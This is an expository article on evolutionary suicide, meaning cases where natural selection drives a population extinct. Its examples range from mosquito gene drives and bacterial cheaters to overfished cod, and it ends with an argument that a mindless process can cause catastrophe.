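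Researchers have also built selfish elements to control the mosquitoes that spread malaria. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes one inserted into *doublesex*, a gene that *Anopheles gambiae* needs for normal female development. The element contains instructions for an enzyme that cuts the intact version of the gene on the matching chromosome. When the cell repairs the cut, it usually copies the element across, so about 96% of a male carrier's offspring and 99% of a female's inherit it.

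Males with one or two copies bred normally. Females with one copy had about half the usual number of larvae, and those with two developed partly as males, could not bite and laid no eggs. The element can still spread while it is rare, because nearly all carriers then have one copy and the extra inheritance more than makes up for the females' reduced fertility.

The researchers set up two cages, each with 300 normal females, 150 normal males and 150 males carrying one copy of the element, so 12.5% of all copies of the gene contained it at the start. They began each new generation with 650 eggs. In one cage, every mosquito carried the element by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share of carriers stayed at 65–70% from generation 4 to generation 8 and reached 100% in generation 11. That population died out in generation 12.

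In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in cages about 300 times as large. Young and old mosquitoes lived together in these cages and could swarm and search for food. The element eliminated all four populations that received it, 245 to 311 days after release. Two populations without it survived, laying more than 10,000 eggs on average over the final month. Egg numbers in the treated cages fell clearly only after the element had passed 90%, so egg counts would have given little warning.

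People carefully chose the target in these experiments. An earlier drive targeting a different fertility gene had failed because mutations that resisted the cutting appeared as early as the second generation and spread. The part of *doublesex* that Kyrou and colleagues selected hardly varies between mosquitoes, probably because most changes would stop it working. Neither they nor Hammond and colleagues found a resistant mutation that left the gene functional. But once the carriers were in the cage, nobody controlled the element's spread. It became common the way a natural driver would, because more young than usual inherited it.

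A cage has no immigrants and no empty places to recolonise, so the results don't show that the drive would eliminate a wild species. People may also be able to limit the drive's spread. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* reports that mosquitoes with a gene that blocks the cutting enzyme inhibited the drive in caged populations. In November 2026, SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa" and asked who would control its use.

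### Cancer and the tumours that outlive their hosts

Selection also acts among the cells of a single body. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide more often, or keeps it from dying when it should, leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Further mutations can make those descendants grow even faster or spread to other organs. If the resulting tumour kills the patient, the tumour cells die too.

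Kareva (2011), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism*, modelled how tumour cells could destroy themselves. Many tumour cells break down sugar without using oxygen, which is faster but yields about 2 units of energy per sugar molecule instead of about 30. It also releases lactic acid, which can poison competing cells. In the model, the population grew at first, then collapsed once about 10% of cells used this method, because the acid killed cells faster than they could divide. Kareva calls this evolutionary suicide. The 10% figure depends on the values chosen for the model, which covers the death of the cells but not of the patient.

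A driving gene passes from parent to offspring and can build up over many generations until it endangers the species, but an ordinary tumour starts afresh in each body and ends there. Animals do inherit defences against cancer, and selection among animals maintains these defences at least until the age when breeding ends.

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another as living cells. Dogs pass one of these cancers on during mating. It began in a single animal several thousand years ago and usually doesn't kill its host. Unlike an ordinary tumour, a tumour that spreads this way can gain from keeping its host alive, because the host then has more time to infect others.

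The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial about the size of a small dog, has a much deadlier contagious cancer. Devil facial tumour disease was first seen in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996. It spreads when devils bite each other's faces, and it kills most of those it infects. Devil numbers have fallen steeply since then. Like a sexually transmitted infection, the disease can keep spreading as the population shrinks, because devils bite each other while mating and still seek mates when few are left. Biologists therefore feared that it would drive the species extinct.

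That has not happened, and devils survive in small numbers even in places that have had the disease for more than two decades. Some of their genes have changed in ways that suggest they are evolving resistance. Some researchers think the disease's spread has slowed enough for devils to coexist with it, but others dispute this. A second transmissible cancer, discovered in south-eastern Tasmania in 2014, adds to the danger.

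## Has selection-driven extinction been observed?

Selection has driven populations extinct in the laboratory, but nobody has documented a complete case in the wild. The best evidence comes from bacteria that survive starvation by cooperating. Other well-known examples show only part of the process, and one involves no evolution.

### What would count as proof

A convincing case has to establish three things:

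1. Selection spread the trait. Chance can also make a trait common, and so can the environment, for example when better food makes every animal larger.
2. The population could have persisted in the same environment without the trait.
3. The spread of the trait caused the extinction.

The third is easy to overlook. In Haldane's example of two annual plants, type A replaces type B just as fast when both are dying out. If a drought killed both, someone who watched A replace B until the last plant died might wrongly blame A.

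A simulation can run the ideal test, which is to compare the same population with and without evolution. Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, modelled soil bacteria that release enzymes to break down dead organic matter. The enzymes also feed neighbouring cells, so a cell that makes slightly less enzyme keeps more carbon for its own growth and loses little food. At the start, every cell put half of the carbon it took up into enzymes. The simulation included ten populations, each at a single well-mixed site. Without mutation, each population fluctuated around ten cells. With mutation, enzyme production fell until the bacteria could barely feed themselves, and most of the populations died out. Populations this small can die out by chance, but the comparison still isolates the effect of evolution. Laboratory experiments can approximate this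 comparison by growing some cultures with a trait and others without it.

The main cases compare with this standard as follows:

| Case | Did selection spread the trait? | Was the population viable without it? | Did the spread cause extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bacteria with cheaters | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some cultures |
| Yeast with cheaters | Yes | Yes | Only together with a sudden shock |
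| Bacteria that acidify their medium | No trait spread | Not tested | No |
| Overfished cod | Probably | Doubtful while heavy fishing continued | No, fishing caused the collapse |
| Large mammals in the fossil record | Uncertain | Unknown | Unknown |

The extinctions through larger bodies, more cautious prey and reduced migration that earlier sections described remain results of models.

### Bacteria that stop cooperating

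*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts other bacteria in swarms. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. Fewer than one in ten become tough spores that can survive until food returns, and many of the others die. The cells have to exchange chemical signals to build the mound. Cheaters are mutants that fail to make a necessary signal. They form few or no spores alone, but when mixed with normal cells they respond to the others' signals and form more than their share of the spores.

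A cheater's advantage can be large. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports an experiment in which one cheater strain made up 1% of the cells before starvation and about 25% of the spores afterwards. If it kept the same advantage in a second round, it would make up about 92% of the spores, and few cells would be left to produce the signal. Cooperation can then fail abruptly. With another signalling mutant, mounds still formed when there was one mutant to each normal cell, but only a few formed at two to one and none at four to one.

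In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested what cheaters do to a whole population over several cycles of growth and starvation. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's own account of the experiment, they mixed each of three genetically distinct cheaters with normal cells, starting with 1% cheaters and 99% cooperators. In each of five cycles, the bacteria grew in nutrient-rich broth and then starved for five days on agar plates. A population that formed few spores had little to grow from in the next cycle.

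The experiment produced four outcomes:

- Cheaters persisted at high frequency and hardly affected the size of the population.
- Cheaters persisted, but only after the population had crashed.
- Cheaters died out and the normal cells survived.
- The whole population died out.

The third outcome makes sense because cheaters depend on normal cells to form spores, so they may be the first to disappear when cheating causes the population to crash.

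The fourth case passes all three tests, which makes it evolutionary suicide in a laboratory culture. The cheaters began as a small minority and spread because they left more spores. Normal cells can survive starvation without cheaters, but the cheaters' spread removed the cooperation that every cell needed to survive.

However, the researchers added the cheaters themselves, kept the bacteria well mixed, and imposed the starvation. In nature, the cheaters would have to arise by mutation. That doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022) report in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* that such cheaters readily appear and increase in laboratory populations of this species.

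Mutation can also undo the damage. In one of the mixtures, a cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which the laboratory named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and its cheater ancestor could not exploit it. So a culture heading for extinction after two or three cycles might recover if the right mutation appeared in time.

The National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) points out that the laboratory work does not tell us how natural such crashes are. The evidence suggests that cheaters have few opportunities in the wild. Jahan and colleagues describe a study that sequenced 120 bacterial lines from six wild fruiting bodies. Within each fruiting body, the lines differed by only a few recent mutations, so they were close relatives, and a cheater in such a group mostly meets other cheaters.

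A mixed culture of *Myxococcus* can also die out without any cheating. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, took nine spore-forming strains from distant places and starved them in all 36 possible pairs. Most pairs produced fewer spores than expected. When the researchers repeated one pairing at a lower density, no spores survived, although each strain had formed many on its own. The two strains had harmed each other, and no trait had spread from rarity, so this case fails the first test even though the final result looks the same as in the 2003 experiment.

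More recent work has found cheaters causing collapse in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When its only substantial food is a protein such as casein, it has to release enzymes that digest the protein outside the cell. *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes a mutant that cannot release these enzymes and hardly grows alone; its broth is still clear after 48 hours. The researchers mixed 10% of these mutants with 90% of their parent strain. The mutants increased rapidly, and the population collapsed in three separate experiments. Cloudiness and green pigment, two signs of growth, declined as the mutants spread. This is strong evidence of collapse but weaker evidence of extinction, because a clear broth can still contain living cells.

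A 2024 study of the same species, *Putting theory to the test*, shows how hard the outcome is to predict. The researchers grew cheaters and cooperators in a chemostat, a vessel that fresh medium flows into while old culture flows out. Four replicate cultures behaved differently, so they added a new, faster-growing mutant to their mathematical model to explain the differences. In the model, this mutant was a descendant of the original cheaters in two replicates, a new cheater descended from normal cells in a third, and an improved cooperator in the fourth. The researchers then searched three of the cultures for such mutants. The fate of the population may depend on which mutation comes next, even in a simple vessel with two known strains.

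### Yeast that survive until the next shock

Baker's yeast can live on table sugar, but it first has to split the sugar with an enzyme that works just outside the cell membrane. About 99% of the simpler sugars this releases drift away to other cells. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed enzyme-making yeast with cheaters, which had had the gene for the enzyme deleted. Every day they moved 1/667 of each culture to fresh medium.

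Yeast that make the enzyme have a strong Allee effect. In a dense culture, they release plenty of sugar for one another. In a sparse one, most of the sugar is too dilute to use, and the cells grow so slowly that the daily dilution removes them faster than they multiply. Cheaters do best in dense cultures because they get the sugar without the burden of making the enzyme, but enzyme makers do better in sparse cultures because each keeps about 1% of the sugar it releases.

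Cheaters therefore spread until only about 9% of the cells made the enzyme, and then stopped. The population settled at about 57,800 cells per microlitre, compared with 59,600 in cultures without cheaters, so it did not collapse.

Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures by a factor of 32,000 for a single day, much more than usual. All six cultures without cheaters recovered, and all six with cheaters died out. At the average densities, a culture of 200 microlitres would start the next day with about 370 cells, with or without cheaters. All 370 make the enzyme in a culture without cheaters, but only about 31 do in a culture with them, which is too few to release enough sugar for growth.

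A smaller but lasting change had a similar effect. When the researchers suddenly raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When they made the same change in two steps, ten days apart, all six survived. The cultures without cheaters survived both treatments.

In the dying cultures, the *share* of enzyme makers was rising. As in the body-size model, selection had reversed too late. By the time it favoured cooperation again, the cells were too sparse to recover.

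The yeast pass the first two tests, but the result on the third is mixed, because it took both the cheaters and the shock to kill the cultures. This is close to evolutionary deterioration, in which selection weakens a population and an accident then wipes it out. But here the population shrank by only about 3%, so daily cell counts would have shown almost no sign of danger, even though the strongest shock the population could survive became about five times smaller.

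In an experiment by Michael Travisano and colleagues, bacterial populations also became less stable, crashing more often as they adapted to a stressful environment (cited in Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir 2018, *Parallels and promising directions*).

### Bacteria that poison their surroundings

A soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* can wipe itself out within a day. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew it in a medium with 1% glucose. As the bacteria fed, they released acids that took the medium from neutral to a pH of about 4, which is roughly as acidic as tomato juice and too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells.

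Adding enough buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, saved the bacteria, which confirms that the acid killed them. Slowing their growth also helped, because fewer bacteria made less acid. They survived when given less glucose, and moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt kept some of them alive. At an intermediate level of buffer, cultures that started dense died out and cultures that started sparse survived, the reverse of an Allee effect, in which sparse populations do worse.

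Ratzke and colleagues tested 21 soil bacteria that strongly change the acidity of their medium, and five destroyed themselves when the medium contained little buffer. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that *Pseudomonas veronii* destroys itself by making its medium too alkaline rather than too acidic.

Ratzke and colleagues call this "ecological suicide", a term easily confused with evolutionary suicide. The cultures consisted of a single strain, which released acid throughout the experiment. No mutant replaced an older type. The bacteria would have died in the same way even if they had been unable to mutate, so the case fails the first test.

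Evolution may still have produced this behaviour. A bacterium that consumes glucose faster than its neighbours gets more of it, while the acid harms them all equally. Ratzke and colleagues therefore speculate that ecological suicide could be the end product of evolutionary suicide. Some support comes from another group of bacteria, *Burkholderia*. Normal strains use chemical signals to detect crowding and then change their metabolism, which keeps them from destroying themselves as mutants without the signalling do.

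Supporting this speculation would require an experiment that mixes a few fast acid-producers with slower relatives that survive on their own, and shows that the fast ones spread and then kill the culture. It would also matter how the bacteria normally live. In a flask, the acid can't escape and no survivors arrive from outside. In soil, a strain might often exhaust the food on one grain and die there, but persist on the grains around it.

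### Fish that breed too young

Fishing puts strong selection on fish, because boats usually catch the larger and older ones. If boats catch half the fish every year from the age of two, and nothing else kills them, a quarter of two-year-olds live to the age of four but only one in sixteen lives to six. A fish that starts breeding at four can therefore leave more offspring than one that waits until six, even though it is smaller and lays fewer eggs.

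David Conover and Stephan Munch tested the effect of size-selective fishing in 2002 with Atlantic silversides, small fish that breed after a year. In some tanks they removed the largest 90% of the fish in each generation, and in others the smallest 90%. After four generations, the catch from the tanks that had lost their largest fish weighed about half as much as the catch from the others. The experiment shows that size-selective fishing can cause a population to evolve to be less productive, though none of the populations died out.

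The most discussed case in the wild is the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, which became so scarce that Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Esben Olsen and colleagues reported in 2004 that the cod had been maturing at younger ages and smaller sizes for years before the collapse. Fishing can cause part of such a change without evolution, because the remaining fish may have more food, grow faster and mature earlier. Olsen's team allowed for this by estimating how likely a fish of a given age and size was to mature, and the trend remained.

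Genetic studies have been less consistent. In 2021, Malin Pinsky and colleagues compared the DNA of cod caught in the early and middle twentieth century with that of modern cod and found no sign that fishing had caused large genetic changes, though small changes in many genes would be harder to detect. In 2025, Kwi Young Han and colleagues reported genetic evidence that fishing had favoured slower growth in cod from the eastern Baltic.

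Selection probably did change some of these stocks, but it is a poor explanation for their collapse. Fishing removed the fish directly, and a stock that had not evolved at all could have collapsed under the same pressure. Early breeding may even have helped the cod hold out, since more of them left young before being caught. But if fishing stops, a stock of small, early-breeding fish may lay fewer eggs and recover more slowly than its ancestors would have. In that case selection would have weakened the population, though people would still be the main cause of its decline.

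### Traits that go with extinction

In some groups in the fossil record, species with a trait that probably helped individuals went extinct more often. Jablonski gives large body size in mammals as an example. A larger animal can win more fights and escape more predators, but large species usually have fewer members and breed more slowly.

Comparisons between living species point to two similar conflicts, which Jablonski also mentions: self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A plant that fertilises its own seeds puts two copies of its genes into each and can still pass on a third by pollinating a neighbour, while a plant that relies on others puts one copy into its own seed and one into a neighbour's. An asexual female puts no resources into sons. Both ways of reproducing can spread quickly, but they reduce the mixing of genes that helps a species adapt to new diseases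 and climates.

These patterns are suggestive, but they have problems meeting all three tests. First, a trend across species need not come from selection among individuals. Most mammals have always been small. If some lineages grow and others shrink at random, those near the smallest possible size can only get larger, so the average rises even if selection never favours large animals. Jablonski considers this the best explanation for the overall increase in mammal size. Hoofed mammals in Europe and North America also became larger as a group, but researchers found that size generally did not increase within each lineage. Larger species must have arisen more often or lasted longer, which is almost the opposite of large size leading to extinction.

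The second and third tests need information that fossils rarely preserve. Among marine molluscs, for instance, species with a wide geographic range tend to survive longer, so a trait that is common in species with small ranges will be associated with extinction even if it does no harm. Or, as with the ostracods, the trait may only have made a species less able to cope with a changing environment.

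### Why a natural case would be hard to recognise

When a trait destroys a population, evidence of its role tends to be lost too. By the end, almost every member carries the trait, so few are left without it for comparison, and once the population is extinct, no one can test how it would have fared without the trait.

People also tend to blame an extinction on the final shock. Anyone who found the dead yeast cultures would notice the unusual dilution long before they thought to count the cheaters. In the wild, the final shock might be a cold winter or an epidemic. A report on the extinction would name the weather or the disease, which could be correct but still leave out why the population had become so easy to kill.

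The extinction of a species known only from fossils is also hard to date. The youngest known fossil almost always predates the extinction, so finding a younger one can rule out an accepted cause, as happened with the Irish elk.

Even perfect records of a single population might not settle the question. Suppose populations without a trait have a 1% chance of dying out each year, and the trait raises this to 3%. Over ten years, about 10 out of 100 populations without the trait would die out, and about 26 out of 100 with it. The trait would be responsible for most of the losses in the second group, but a biologist who studied one of those 26 populations could not tell whether it was one of the roughly 10 that would have died out anyway.

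Researchers could see the difference by studying many separate populations of one species, such as fish in isolated lakes or insects on small islands. They would need to record how common the trait was before any population disappeared, check that selection was spreading it, and compare populations in similar conditions. DNA from museum specimens could help by showing whether a variant was spreading decades before a population vanished. The work would be slow and would have to begin while the populations still looked healthy.

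## Why has selection not destroyed most species?

Biologists have offered two explanations for why life has lasted for billions of years even though selection can so easily favour traits that ruin a population. One is that selection does destroy species, perhaps often, but nobody recognises these extinctions, and the species alive today are the ones that escaped. The other is that most populations have mechanisms that stop a harmful trait, or limit its damage, before it destroys them.

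### What the survival of life rules out

Life can persist even if selection often drives species extinct, as long as new species arise at least as fast as old ones disappear. Suppose that every million years, 20% of species die out and another 20% split in two. The number of species stays the same whether selection causes 1% of the extinctions or half of them. The survival of life therefore rules out only a mechanism that kills most species before they can split.

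As Parvinen's review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) points out, the great majority of species that ever lived are extinct, and evolutionary suicide could explain some of these losses. But we can't tell from the number of extinct species how many died out this way.

Self-destruction could also be common among all the species that ever arose but rare among those alive now. Suppose that half of all new species have a trait that destroys them after 100,000 years on average, while the other half last five million years. The species with the trait disappear 50 times as fast, so at any moment they make up only about 2% of living species. A biologist surveying living species would conclude that such traits hardly ever arise. Fossils would give the same impression, because short-lived species leave few of them.

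The University of Zurich's press release *Aggressive male mating behavior can endanger species* (2011) attributes the rarity of severe sexual conflict partly to the extinction of species whose mating caused too many injuries. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from living species, because they would look the same if those species had never existed.

A better test is to look for populations that are on their way to extinction now. In the example above, one living species in fifty would be. The tortoises of Golem Grad may be such a population, but one candidate is little evidence of how common the process is. So the first answer could be right, but nobody knows how many extinctions it explains. It also doesn't explain what the survivors had that the others lacked.

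### Costs and resistance

Most simply, selection can stop short of destroying a species when individuals that harm others also harm themselves. *Sexual conflict and the tragedy of the commons* (Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko, 2011) models males that harass females. In the model, a male that harasses more mates more often, but he raises his own risk of death as well as the females'.

If equal numbers of sons and daughters are born, the outcome depends on whether harassment kills more females or more males. If it kills more females, the vicious circle seen in common lizards begins and continues until no females are left. If it kills more males, females come to outnumber them and each female suffers less. A high birth rate doesn't help, because harassment then evolves to a proportionately higher level.

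The researchers also simulated individual animals that inherited different levels of harassment, and ran each version 25 times. All 25 populations died out when harassment killed eight males for every ten females, but 23 survived when it killed twelve males for every ten females. Greater danger to males doesn't necessarily make them harass less. In the surviving populations of the mathematical model, each male could still harass a great deal, but there were few males.

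Females can also evolve defences. In a third version of the simulation, harassment again did little harm to the males themselves, but females could inherit resistance. Full resistance blocked all the harm to a female but halved the number of young she bore. All 25 populations survived and averaged about 1,770 animals at the end, compared with about 970 when the only protection was that harassment harmed males more.

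In real species, some defences burden females more than others. Female bedbugs have evolved a tougher outer shell, which may greatly reduce the number of young they can produce, while female seed beetles kick males away with little harm to themselves. But resistance won't always evolve when a population needs it. If harassing females does males very little harm, harassment becomes so severe in the model that females no longer benefit from resisting. Defences may also evolve too late if males evolve faster than females.

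### Relatives, neighbours and police

Selection favours harming others less when they are relatives, because relatives probably carry the same genes. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cells gather into a slug that crawls to a new place. Slugs containing several clones travel less well than slugs made of one clone, which suggests that conflict between unrelated cells slows them down. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus*, cheaters also have few opportunities where their neighbours are close kin.

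Dividing a population into groups can also restrain a harmful trait. Suppose that ten aggressive and ten gentle male water striders live in two ponds, and that an aggressive male fathers twice as many young as a gentle one in the same pond. The numbers are invented:

| | Pond A | Pond B | Average per male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive males | 8 | 2 | |
| Gentle males | 2 | 8 | |
| Young per aggressive male | 10 | 60 | 20 |
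| Young per gentle male | 5 | 30 | 25 |

Aggressive males do better in each pond but worse overall, because most of them live where harassed females produce few young. A 2009 study by Eldakar and colleagues, cited by Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko, reported this pattern in real water striders. The effect requires groups with different mixes of males. If both ponds had the same mix, aggressive males would do better overall too.

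Some societies police their members. In many bee and wasp species, workers can lay their own eggs, which takes effort away from raising the queen's young. Other workers often eat these eggs, so laying them brings little benefit. Most animals lack this check because they have no colony to police them.

Cells suppress parts of their own DNA in a similar way. In the transposon model by Davies and colleagues, hosts survived in the long run only if they destroyed the RNA or protein that transposons use to copy themselves. The last common ancestor of all animals, plants and fungi already had a defence of this type. This is consistent with the idea that complex life depends on such defences, but they also work against viruses, so transposons may not be the only reason they have lasted.

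Cells suppress transposons only partly. About 15% of the RNA that human reproductive cells produce still comes from transposons. When researchers weakened the main defence in fruit flies, the amount of transposon RNA in the ovaries rose as much as 30-fold. Transposons also evolve ways around these defences. In primates, a protein blocks one family of transposons by attaching to a particular stretch of their DNA, and some members of the family have lost that stretch. The loss lets them escape the block but also makes them less active.

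Cheating can also harm the cheat. In the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, some cells die to form a stalk that lifts the others, which become spores. A cell that loses *dimA*, one of the genes needed for making stalk, can avoid this death, but it also makes spores less well, so it gains little.

### Biofilms that shield cooperators

Many bacteria live in biofilms, which are layers of cells held together by slime that the cells produce. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) models how a biofilm can protect bacteria that cooperate.

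In their model, bacteria grow in a vessel through which liquid constantly flows. Cooperators release an enzyme that breaks protein down into food, and some of them form a biofilm on the wall. Cheaters make neither the enzyme nor a biofilm and float in the liquid. The biofilm holds on to much of the enzyme released inside it, so its members get most of the benefit. Cells that come loose from the biofilm also restock the liquid with cooperators.

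Without a biofilm, cheaters caused a collapse in all 500,000 simulations. To test the biofilm, the researchers first found 100,000 sets of conditions in which cooperators could live both on the wall and in the liquid, and then added cheaters:

| Outcome with a biofilm | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Cooperators and cheaters coexisted | 74.2% |
| Cheaters died out | 13.1% |
| Everything collapsed | 0.056% (56 runs) |
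| Other, such as a biofilm surviving while the liquid lost its bacteria | about 12% |

The collapses happened when the biofilm stayed too small, for example because cells attached slowly and washed off quickly.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers selected favourable conditions only for the runs with a biofilm. The model also keeps cheaters out of the biofilm, whereas real biofilms can contain them. Lynn and colleagues still expect a similar result with cheaters in the biofilm, because patches made up only of cooperators are thicker and hold more of the enzyme. They also note that in some species the same chemical signalling controls both the enzyme and the slime. A mutant that saves energy by losing the signalling therefore also loses access to the biofilm.

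### Brakes that stop a population near the edge

Cannibalism can reverse the direction of selection. In the predator model by Hin and de Roos, selection for better hunting ruined the young's ability to feed. Cannibal adults eat some of the young that would have grown up to hunt, so the prey become more numerous. The prey then eat more of the food they share with the young predators, and selection favours young that feed well.

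Although cannibalism can protect the predators, it also narrows the range of body types with which they can survive at all when the adults feed only on animals. In some versions of the model with little cannibalism, evolution stops just short of the tipping point. The predators could remain there indefinitely in a constant environment, but a disturbance or an unusually large mutation could push them past it.

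Variation among individuals can also keep a population at the edge of extinction from dying out for a while, as the earlier simulations of sexual populations showed. How much it helps depends on which types are common. The model in *When the Allee threshold is an evolutionary trait* (2020) lets individuals inherit different Allee thresholds, so some types can increase at lower densities than others. In one set of simulations, a population died out if its thresholds were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, which left few individuals with low thresholds. A population of the same size survived if its thresholds were concentrated near 0.2.

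Variation also speeds up evolution, which can help or harm a population. In *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, a population under growing external stress could avoid collapse by adapting quickly, because its tipping point moved as it adapted. But if selection itself is driving the population towards collapse, faster evolution makes it collapse sooner.

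### When less selfish species replace more selfish ones

Selection within a population spreads a brake if it benefits the individuals that have it, not because it saves the species. A brake can also arise as a by-product of something else. Some species therefore have strong brakes and others weak ones. In 2007, Rankin and colleagues modelled what happens to such a mixture of species over a long time. They argued that *species-level selection*, in which some species survive or split more often than others because of their traits, removes the most selfish species.

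Their first model contains two species that live on partly the same resources. Members of species 1 can put effort into fighting each other, for example over breeding sites. If the others put a share *z* of their effort into fighting and a mutant puts in *z*′, the mutant's success relative to the species as a whole is proportional to

(*z*′/*z*)^*a* × (1 − *z*′)

The first factor is what the mutant gains by fighting more than its neighbours, and *a* measures the strength of this incentive. The second factor is the mutant's own loss from fighting. Selection increases fighting until *z* reaches *a*/(1 + *a*), which is about 9% if *a* is 0.1.

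If species 1 lived alone, this much fighting would reduce its numbers by only about 9%. But if species 2 doesn't fight, it drives species 1 extinct before fighting reaches that level. Species 2 turns the shared resources into young more efficiently, so it can keep growing when too little is left for species 1 to replace its dead. If the incentive to fight is halved, both species survive, but species 1 becomes much rarer. So a trait far too mild to cause evolutionary suicide can still lead to extinction when there is a competitor.

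Rankin and colleagues then simulated species with randomly chosen incentives. Within each species, selfishness evolved to the level its incentive favoured, and a species died out if its density fell too low. In one version, each species lived alone. In the other, species sometimes split, and each new species differed slightly from its parent in its incentive and in the resources it used. The researchers repeated each version until they had 500 runs with survivors. They did this under two assumptions about how much selfishness harms the population, and the median incentives were:

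| | First assumption | Second assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Survivors that lived alone | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| Survivors in a community | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The middle row shows the effect of the survivor filter. Each species living alone kept the same incentive throughout, so the median fell only because species with high incentives died out more often. Competition with other species then roughly halved the median again.

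Selection among species is slow, because species arise and die out far less often than individuals do, and biologists such as John Maynard Smith had argued that it is also weak. But in this model, it doesn't have to overcome selection among individuals. Selfish individuals still win within every species, and selection among species changes which species remain.

Haldane had proposed something similar in 1939 to explain why animals and plants are "not quite such ruthlessly efficient strugglers" as Darwinism would suggest. Helena Cronin, a historian of Darwinism, suggested in 1993 that he was playing to socialist ideology. The simulation shows that his idea can work without appeal to the good of the species.

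The process requires many species that differ in how much their members gain from selfishness. For example, an animal whose food grows in dense patches can gain more by fighting over it than one whose food is scattered. New species must inherit these differences from the species they split from. Selfish species must die out repeatedly, and less selfish ones must be there to replace them.

Research on rotifers, tiny aquatic animals, supports the role of competitors, although it concerned sexual reproduction rather than selfishness. In work that Rankin and colleagues cite, the costs of sexual reproduction did not affect a population's density when it lived alone, but when other species were present, more sexual reproduction raised the risk that those species would drive the population extinct.

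Another possible explanation for the restraint of living species is that the incentive to be selfish was never strong enough to endanger many species. Rankin and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations predict that living species lack fatal levels of selfishness. They suggest distinguishing between the two by studying what happens when species arrive in new regions. If their explanation is right, species with intense internal conflict should more often lose to unfamiliar competitors, and extreme conflict should be rarer in communities with many species.

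Even powerful species-level selection can't rescue a population that is destroying itself. A species with a strong incentive to fight still evolves to fight, and the community becomes less selfish only after that species goes extinct and others replace it. If there is only one population, nothing can replace it. Surviving for millions of years doesn't show that a species is safe, because species-level selection removes a species only after it has evolved far enough to destroy itself, and a surviving species may still be evolving towards that point.

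## Do these cases show that danger needs no desire?

No cell in the *Myxococcus* cultures that died out wanted the others to die. Several writers have built a general argument on facts like this. Its target is the view that a system without real goals can't cause a catastrophe, and it runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has no mind. It has no aims, no foresight and no malice.
2. Selection has destroyed populations that would otherwise have survived.
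3. So a process without a mind can cause a catastrophe.
4. The claim that a system without real goals cannot be catastrophic is therefore false.

The argument is valid because one counterexample refutes a claim about all systems. It holds even if selection doesn't truly optimize anything, as long as selection reliably favours some types over others. But a critic could say that desire caused the harm in two of the cases, because male lizards that injure females want to mate, and people designed the gene that eliminated the caged mosquitoes for that purpose. The bacteria are a better example. Researchers added the cheaters and imposed the starvation, but nobody chose which cells would leave more spores, and the cells wanted nothing.

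A critic might also reply that the death of a culture in a dish is too small to count as a catastrophe. The critic could then limit the claim that danger needs desire to large disasters, but would have to explain why a large disaster needs a goal when a small one does not.

### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky makes the case for the first premise in *An Alien God*, an essay about how little evolution resembles a designer. Selection spreads a gene only if the gene causes more copies of itself. Old elephants, for example, starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A gene that gave them a painless death wouldn't change how many offspring they have, since they no longer breed, so selection doesn't spread it.

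*Evolving to Extinction* supports the second premise, partly with invented cases. One is a gene whose carriers sacrifice themselves to save the species from extinction. Each rescue makes the gene rarer, and once it has disappeared, the next threat destroys the species. Another gene copies DNA perfectly. Its carriers avoid harmful mutations and can still acquire useful ones by mating with others, so the gene spreads to everyone. The species then has no new mutations, and it dies out when an ice age comes. This isn't evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, because the ice age kills the species and selection only removes its means of adapting. Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had ever observed a disease evolving to extinction, but thought it had probably happened many times. Neither essay discusses AI.

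In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how a mindless process can be so effective. A Victorian critic had complained that Darwin's theory put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator. Dennett accepted the description but defended the theory, comparing it with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. He called this "competence without comprehension". For example, a cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. There is a good reason for this behaviour, but neither the chick nor natural selection represents it.

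Dennett was explaining good design, not disasters. He also thought that as a machine grows more competent, the claim that it comprehends nothing becomes less convincing. His account therefore supports the first premise without implying that AI systems must remain mindless.

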